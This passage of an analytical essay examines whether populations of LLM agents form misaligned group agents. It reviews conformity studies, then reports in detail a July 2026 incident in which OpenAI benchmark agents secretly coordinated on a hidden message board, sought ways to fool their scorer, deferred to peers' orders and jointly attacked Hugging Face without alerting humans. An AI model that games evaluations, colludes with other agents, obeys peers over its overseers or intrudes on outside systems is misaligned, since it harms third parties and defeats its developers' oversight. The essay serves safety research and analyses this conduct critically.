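However, capable models did not reliably recover from a bad start. In an earlier experiment with people, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups. Among the models, the average change was close to zero when the songs were sorted by popularity.

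Newer models can still change sides under peer pressure. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave ten agents firm positions for or against subsidies for electric cars. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side for 20 rounds. With discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did, whereas GPT-4.1 agents did not switch sides. Changing sides is not always bad. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that following the majority was associated with better group results when the majority's answer was better than the agent's own, and with worse results when it was worse.

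De Marzo and colleagues' prompt may exaggerate conformity because it contains little except the peers' opinions. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models that can reliably solve a task conform to a wrong group only 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's experiments, and that each model conforms most on the tasks it finds hardest. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) found that groups of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 agents that initially gave some credence to a flat Earth moved about 46 points away from it on a 100-point scale, but Gemini agents averaged their starting views. So whether a population can settle on a plain falsehood depends on the model.

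Yang also found that an impersonal number moves a model's answer about as much as a neighbour's opinion does, so the agents may be treating their peers as evidence rather than trying to fit in. A population can't settle on a bad opinion by conforming if its agents ignore each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports little influence between agents and no consensus on Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents.

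### Group size can reverse a preference

In the bridge example, everyone can see everyone else's opinion. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026, first posted in 2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues gave agents much less information. When two randomly chosen agents meet, each picks one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group.

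An agent that remembers up to five meetings can be in only 1,365 states, counting the shorter memories it has at the start. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate populations without rerunning the model. This let them study groups of two to a million agents, according to Quadir, a communications officer at one of the universities involved. They used four models and eleven pairs of words.

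Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had, or created one where they had none. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three agreed on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 always. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

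Interaction could also reverse a preference. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". This is possible because an agent's first choice doesn't determine how it reacts to a mixed record. Suppose that after a failed match, agents switch from "straight" to "gay" more readily than from "gay" to "straight". In a very small group, the first few choices soon fill every agent's memory and determine which word the group agrees on. In a larger group, agents see many mixed records before they agree, so their greater readiness to switch to "gay" can outweigh their initial preference.

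It is doubtful whether such a group is misaligned. The agents' assigned goal is to score points, and they score equally well with either word. Flint and colleagues say that by misalignment they mean a gap between individual preferences and the group's result, not a departure from human values. The finding matters more for testing, because someone who tested Llama agents individually or in groups of five would not have seen the reversal.

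### Moral judgements after discussion

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, where the group's answer is easier to compare with human values. One dilemma was whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated the harmful act from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (acceptable), either alone or after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself.

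When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, groups rated the act as more acceptable than models did alone. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when flipping a switch diverts a danger towards one person. All six models shifted. The odds were about five times as high for Gemma 3 and about 1.8 times as high for GPT-4.1, whose shift was significant only in groups of three.

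Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for many, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. The models varied more. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a moral rule when the benefits were large, but Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of some actions with the worst overall results. Even a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would find that hard to defend.

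Conformity to an initial majority can't fully explain these shifts, because the members were copies of one model and the group moved away from the answers that model gives on its own. Whether the shift makes the group less aligned depends on the standard used to judge it. A utilitarian might welcome GPT-4.1's change, but a hospital that forbids doctors to harm one patient to help others would not.

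### Synergy: when a group is more than its parts

A group may reach different judgements from its members and still be only a collection of individuals reacting to each other. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) proposes a way to measure whether a group is more than that, based on *synergy*, which is information that several parts give jointly but none gives alone. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at each end of the stairs. If all four combinations of switch positions are equally likely, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, but knowing both lets you predict it with certainty, so the switches have one bit of synergy.

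In Riedl's main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a number, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reason alike, they all lower their guesses when the total is too high, making it too low, and then all raise them again. To succeed, some have to change their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

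One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

*S* = *I*(error now; next error) − sum of *I*(each agent's guess now; next error)

Here *I* is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. A positive *S* indicates synergy. But if several agents provide the same information, the formula subtracts it several times, so *S* can be negative even when there is some synergy.

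Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, and the second also gave each agent a persona with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy was above zero on average with all three prompts. However, only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual significance test on *S*, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the evidence for synergy comes from combining many groups.

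The prompts did change how the agents coordinated. Personas gave them more stable differences in how they guessed, and the last prompt increased these differences. The guesses of three agents together reliably helped to predict the group's next error only with that prompt. Even then, three agents gave no more information than the best two, and the groups did not succeed significantly more often. Synergy by itself didn't predict success, but it helped when the agents also had overlapping information, which Riedl interprets as a sign that they were working towards the same goal.

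Synergy isn't enough to give a system a goal. The staircase switches have as much synergy as two switches can have, but they have no goal. Riedl calls synergy a structural property and notes that it also arises in very simple systems. Conversely, a committee that always repeats its chair's view has a goal if the chair does, but it has almost no synergy, because its members together provide almost no information that one of them doesn't provide alone.

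To test whether the group has a goal, an experimenter would need to intervene, for example by forcing three of the ten agents to guess zero and seeing whether the others made up the difference. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of a collective agent requires a model to predict the effects of changes like this, whereas Riedl's measure uses only the guesses the agents made without interference. Even if the others compensated, each might be reacting on its own to the feedback "too low", so the experimenter would still have to check whether modeling the group as one agent predicted its behavior better than modeling ten separate agents.

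### A stable opinion with no plan behind it

De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. They therefore judge the population by the model's own leaning. A population that prefers pizza but settles on pasta counts as misaligned, and so would one that leans towards a falsehood but settles on the truth. The ordinary sense of "misaligned" requires an outside standard, such as the safety of the people who cross the bridge.

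By that standard, there is a good case for a behavioural verdict, because the city needs to know that the population's advice is unsafe whether or not the population has a mind. Suppose the city asks all 50 agents and follows the majority. If they have settled on the bad outcome, the bridge stays open, and asking them again next week will almost certainly give the same answer. Yet each agent might recommend closing the bridge if the city asked that agent alone. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that conformity often arises in teams of agents without any instruction to conform, so this does not seem to be a rare accident.

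But the city supplies the majority vote. Without that vote, nothing combines the agents' opinions into a decision, and the population cannot act as a unit. Calling the population misaligned then means little more than that most of its agents currently give the wrong answer.

On the motivational reading, "neither aligned nor misaligned" is more accurate. The majority opinion is like a belief in some ways, because it can outlast the agents who started it, influences what new agents say, and resists change. If someone persuaded ten of the 50 agents to close the bridge, nearly all of them would soon change back. But if the city stopped showing agents the list of their peers' opinions, the majority opinion would no longer influence them, and nothing in the population would try to restore the list or spread the opinion some other way. A group that wanted the bridge open would have a reason to do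 both.

Conformity is like competition among the river firms, except that it has no fixed direction. The same 50 agents move towards closing the bridge if support for closing it starts at 45%, and towards keeping it open if that support starts at 35%. Conformity is therefore an agentless optimization process only relative to a starting point.

One can also predict the outcome without treating the population as an agent. The formula for *P* describes a single agent, and a researcher can measure *P* by showing that agent invented lists of peers. De Marzo and colleagues warn that attackers could use such lists to manipulate one model. This weakens their conclusion that individual alignment gives no guarantee of collective safety. An agent that recommends keeping a dangerous bridge open because others do has a fault of its own, which tests with invented peers would reveal. This is clearly a case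 of aligned agents forming a misaligned population only if "aligned" means giving good answers when alone.

Still, testing the members wouldn't tell the city which opinion the population currently holds, because identical agents under identical rules can settle on either one. The city would have to look at the whole population. It could then add six committed agents, collect each agent's answer before showing it the others', or train the agents to hold their views more firmly. None of these remedies involves changing what the population wants. A remedy would have to do that if the agents began to protect the majority, for instance by removing dissenting answers from the list. But these agents can only read the list and give an answer, whereas the OpenAI agents of July 2026 could organize themselves to act.

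## The OpenAI agents that organized themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, formed a group that nobody had designed. In the conformity experiments, by contrast, researchers decided who belonged to each population and what its members could see. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700, without being told to by any human, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

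Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), describes projects with owners and deadlines, and agents that risked their own success for what they called the "collective". This makes the group a better candidate for group agency than the conforming populations were.

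### How the group formed

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag.

An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 had one of these tasks. It had noticed signs of other agents at work, and on the evening of 8 July it posted a request for ideas in a place where they might see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realize that it had started this, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. A board that other agents had started about five hours earlier never became as popular. OpenAI had accidentally wiped an even older board when it rebuilt the service that hosted it.

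The members were mostly agents that had plenty of time and no legitimate way to succeed at their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other task. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

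Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check whether they had used the intended flaw. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this. The group spent days looking for ways to fool it, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn more about the scorer there.

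### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. They estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board, so there is good evidence of which agent wrote what.

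The evidence about why the agents behaved this way is weaker. The investigators couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. Without that access, the investigators couldn't repeat an episode with one detail changed, which is necessary to test Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of a collective agent. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential material, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the published excerpts are paraphrases.

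The investigators also left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was, which would make the group look more like an agent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught them.

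### Signs of a group agent

A group has some claim to beliefs of its own if its records determine what it treats as true while members come and go. The board partly did this for the false belief about scoring. Some agents formed the belief independently by reading the paper, but later arrivals could learn it from the board, along with a rule against looking at their flags by improper means. Members called an agent that had already done so "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find this in its transcript and disqualify it. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look, and a newcomer could follow the rule without having read the paper.

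The group's records could also outlast a member's memory. The agents' virtual computers sometimes restarted without warning, which erased an agent's recent work and its memory of doing it. Messages on the group's board survived, and one agent found posts of its own that it could not remember writing. Agents also used the board to correct each other about these restarts. An early theory was that the computers were running out of memory, but it lost support when other agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free.

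About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for notes. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor decided to delegate and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, which they often divided and passed on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, stresses in the personal account *the hugging face attack surprised me* that such projects lasted for several agents' "lifetimes".

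The investigators roughly estimate that this coordinator sent 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was about 20% on 9 July and 5% by 11 July, when others were directing much of the attack on Hugging Face. So the coordinator did not decide everything for the group. But when 90% of the assignments come from others, a group also needs some way to keep those assignments consistent.

The agents developed rules for this. A HOLD asked others to wait, a VETO blocked a proposal, and some shared resources had an owner. In one team, only one member was allowed to write to a certain location, but the file there disappeared while that member was silent. A teammate had a backup copy and wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It recalled an earlier case in which another member had waited and then acted, so it announced a countdown, heard no objection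 and restored the file. The owner later returned, thanked it and accepted the change. The rule and the precedent explain this outcome better than either agent's wishes do.

The rules could also restrain members. One agent asked the board to approve or veto its plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent dropped it. After some agents accidentally impersonated others, members began signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent an order. Nineteen agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

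Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left. One recruit got permission to go ahead on the condition that it accept "permadeath". Another, KAM1196A, promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. A fellow agent urged it to keep its word because the results would "save hundreds". KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators are not sure that it did.

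Finally, the group changed its method. Hundreds of agents had been working on other ways to fool the scorer when, on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another confirmed that it worked. Among the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. But no member or procedure made this decision for the group. Each agent could see a promising result and switch to that approach on its own.

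### Signs of a crowd

Agents often ignored the rules. One agent that was obeying a HOLD noted that many others were violating it. OpenAI quotes a complaint that another agent's programs kept blocking a queue and that its operators "ignored our pause requests". In another case, an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody answered. The other members had almost no chance to take part in what looked like a group decision.

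People in firms break rules too, so a few violations don't show that the agents' rules were empty. Wijk and colleagues don't say how often agents obeyed, only that the rules' effectiveness varied and that in many cases agents followed them in reasonable ways. But members could be quite loyal to the group, and obey most of the time, and still be unable to act as one unit. If 50 agents share a file and each independently obeys a HOLD 95% of the time, the chance that all of them obey is only about 8%. A firm can avoid this problem by locking the file, but the agents on the board had few ways to enforce anything.

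The sacrifices are also less impressive because many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, since they believed they were already poisoned or had almost no budget left. One agent with a large budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment that put the agent running it at risk removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the danger to its own task was too great and the benefit to others too small.

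This is mainly evidence that the members had not given up their own goals. It is only weak evidence against group agency, since a firm can be an agent even though its employees also consider their own careers. The members were not simply selfish, either. The investigators found many agents sharing discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, very few explicit trades, and no sign of agents that benefited while leaving the work to others.

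Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. This decline is fairly weak evidence about whether the group was only a few leaders and their followers, because many of the followers had stopped too and the attack had produced little of use. The next day another agent was coordinating those that remained, and after 13 July later agents rediscovered the board and took up the practice of signing messages.

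A more serious problem is that the attack had no settled purpose. Many agents joined without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping only to find something interesting. The successor to PHASEONE10841 hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines that ran the ExploitGym tasks. Other agents looked for a connection at its request and found none. It then seemed to lose interest, but hundreds of others carried on for their own reasons. OpenAI judged that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

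It is also hard to find a goal that belonged to the group and not to its members. Each member wanted a passing score, and the group looked for a general method of getting one for all of them. OpenAI could have tested for a separate group goal by convincing every agent that the scorer checked only the flag. If the agents had then submitted their flags and stopped, that would have shown that the group had no goal beyond theirs. If coordinators had kept recruiting members and gathering access for the collective, the case for a separate group goal would be much stronger.

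### What "swarm" and "collective" tell us

The agents sometimes called their group a "swarm" or a "collective". One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work and away from its original task. These remarks don't necessarily mean that the agents had merged into something larger.

Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* gives two reasons for doubt. A language model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. And a model trained on many stories about rebellious AI may imitate them when a prompt identifies it as an AI system. Newport thinks it irresponsible to present selected excerpts as evidence of "a unified sentient entity with malicious intent".

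Both are good reasons not to treat the word "swarm" as evidence. But group agency in List's sense requires neither sentience nor malice, and much of the evidence for it here comes from what agents did, not what they said about themselves. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, an agent obeyed a veto, and some agents ended their own runs during experiments. Newport's doubts apply more strongly to claims about motives, such as whether a volunteer acted out of altruism.

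Newport also described a swarm at first as a program that repeatedly asks a model for its next step and hands some steps to secondary programs so that no single prompt gets too long. On 1 September, after studying the METR report, Newport added a correction saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent programs. The secondary programs in Newport's first description would be parts of one system that OpenAI had assembled, whereas the agents on the board had separate tasks and no assigned leader.

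A reader's comment on the essay uses the intentional stance to defend talk of beliefs and goals. The reader argues that the agents wouldn't have done many of the things they did if they hadn't "believed" that the scorer would check their methods. This prediction is useful and testable, but it would hold equally well if each agent held the belief separately. It therefore supports treating the members as agents but doesn't show that the group was one.

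### A group less aligned than its members?

If the group was itself an agent less aligned than its members, it should have pursued something different from what they would have pursued alone. The difference seems small. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in training that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original anyway, copied it and received a high reward, and the report mentions no help from other agents. The incident is a poor counterexample to the claim that aligned members make an aligned group, because many of the members were not aligned to begin with.

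The group was more capable than its members. Wijk and colleagues think it reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In some experiments, an agent could get information about the scorer only by submitting its answer, which ended its run, so it needed other agents to receive the result. It is less clear how much groups help in general. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which swarms found about as many software flaws as individual agents for the same amount of computation, but expects coordination to help more in real attacks. A group can thus do more harm than its members would separately, even if it has the same goals, because it is better at pursuing those goals.

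At least once, the group behaved better than one of its members might have alone. One agent had thought of emailing the dataset's owner, and without the veto it might have done so.

Anderson also suggests how a group's goals could drift from its founders' goals. An agent with a more ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others and spread its goal. Groups with more persistent goals are also more likely to survive attempts to shut them down. Neither mechanism requires the group to want anything, so an optimization process with no agent behind it could gradually produce a group with ambitious goals. There was little sign of this drift in July. Anderson notes that the swarm stayed focused on its evaluations, although agents did rebuild the board after OpenAI cleared it.

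### Peers who make each other worse

The evidence that peers influenced individual agents is more direct. One agent recognized that attacking a real company was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it". OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. A peer then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent dropped its objection and went ahead. This case allows a comparison of the same agent's behavior before and after the message.

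OpenAI quotes some agents that called the activity unethical and left. But the AI analysis found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead. One agent had started to treat the board as the authority on what was allowed. After gaining access to an outside computing service, it noted that no HOLD forbade using the service and concluded that it was free to look around.

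*When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes a mechanism for this kind of influence. The post draws on research suggesting that language models can adopt different ideas of what they are, such as a single conversation or a whole family of models, and that these ideas affect their behaviour. An agent whose peers address it as part of a swarm might start to imitate others and put the group first, then write messages that encourage the next agent to do the same. The post relies on published excerpts and presents this as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by checking whether language on the board became more collectivist over time, and whether the agents that used such language also deferred more.

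A commenter on the post suggests that the agents helped others because they hoped for help in return. The agents rarely made explicit trades, which is evidence against a strict exchange of favours, but an agent could still expect to benefit eventually from a stronger board.

The reasons agents gave for joining the attack support a simpler explanation. An AI analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and recorded every reason it found.

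| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the software in the task | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, nearly all the agents gave a reason connected with their own scores, and only about a fifth mentioned their peers. The board may have influenced most of them mainly by giving them an opportunity. But stated reasons can miss peer influence, since people who follow a crowd tend to give other reasons for doing so.

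### Agents that learned to take orders

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among agents, and one agent can use a special tool to launch others and delegate tasks to them. OpenAI's technical report says the company trained the main model in the incident to improve its persistence and "multiagent collaboration", among other abilities. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own ways to communicate, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, unauthorized communication stayed about as common overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

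Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this kind of training also taught agents to defer to each other. Much of what happened on the board fits that explanation. The agent that received the GO message reacted as if it had permission: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" KAM1196A reasoned that it should "obey collective" before it tried to delay. Each message came from another test subject, but it resembled the instructions a subagent normally gets from a legitimate superior.

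Deference explains how agents that didn't know each other could organize so quickly even though OpenAI had appointed no leader. It may also explain some of the disorder, because when hundreds of agents can give orders, an agent that readily obeys the latest order will often break an earlier HOLD. But deference can't be the whole explanation, because only a quarter of the agents in the table mentioned an assignment, and agents sometimes vetoed, delayed or refused.

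Researchers could measure how strong the habit is by sending other models the same request as an order, a suggestion or an anonymous note, and by comparing models that have had subagent training with models that haven't. As a comparison, Anderson mentions the UK AI Security Institute's report that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests. Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, but has not confirmed it. Anderson would be less worried if such coordination came from subagent training than if models had learned it as a general strategy for getting things done.

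### Twelve hundred members or one model?

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. One could therefore argue that they were one system running many times rather than a group of distinct agents, which would make their agreement unsurprising.

Some of the apparent coordination seems to have come from the agents' similarity. Newcomers often understood cryptic messages at once, which the investigators think may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. Copies of a program can do the same thing at the same time without having arranged it. Anderson similarly concludes that when a situation leads one copy to misbehave, others in that situation are likely to misbehave too, even if no copy has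 a hidden plan.

However, the copies had different tasks, budgets and information, and each usually cared about its own run. They reminded each other to keep promises and worried about being impersonated by other copies, which a single agent with 1,200 bodies would have no reason to do. They also disagreed about whether the attack was acceptable. On a functional account of agency, an agent's beliefs and goals depend on its current state as well as on the model that runs it, so copies can become different agents once their histories diverge.

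List's conditions also don't require the members of a group agent to have different characters. If A, B and C on the safety committee were copies that had read the same evidence, their votes would presumably never produce the discursive dilemma. But if each copy had read a different test report, they could still disagree in the original pattern, and the committee would still need a rule for combining their votes.

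Sameness does change how much weight the agents' agreement deserves. If seven hundred people independently decide that a plan is sensible, that gives some reason to trust it, but agreement among seven hundred copies that have read the same message may provide little more evidence than one copy's judgment. Sameness also changes the remedy, because retraining one model would alter about 95% of the membership, which no employer could do with its staff.

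### What was misaligned

OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and Hugging Face had an obvious interest in keeping intruders out of its systems. By both standards, the group's conduct was misaligned, and so was the conduct of the roughly 700 members that took part in the attack.

On the motivational reading, the members were misaligned with OpenAI's instructions, since most of them were trying to get a score by means they knew OpenAI had ruled out. The group was an agent to some degree, because it had a shared record, a division of labour and some rules that members obeyed against their own inclination. If it had a goal, the goal was to find a general way to get the same undeserved scores. The group was therefore misaligned in much the same way as its members, and the evidence doesn't show that it was more misaligned than they were.

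Judging the group as a whole is still useful. Studying only PHASEONE10841 would have shown why the board began, but not why its projects continued under a successor. Stopping any one agent would have achieved little, but removing the board would have cut most of the connections between the agents.

OpenAI's remedies nevertheless focus on the individual agents and their environment. The company is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions, and is isolating test environments more strictly. It also found that the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If such measures are enough, the agents probably had no entrenched group goal.

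Cotra fears that a future swarm could recruit newer models and try to align them with "the interests of the swarm". In July, PHASEONE10841 passed its work to a successor, but the successor already had the same task and was pursuing the same score. If a group trained its successors to pursue the group's goals, whatever their own tasks were, it would be much clearer that the group had interests of its own.
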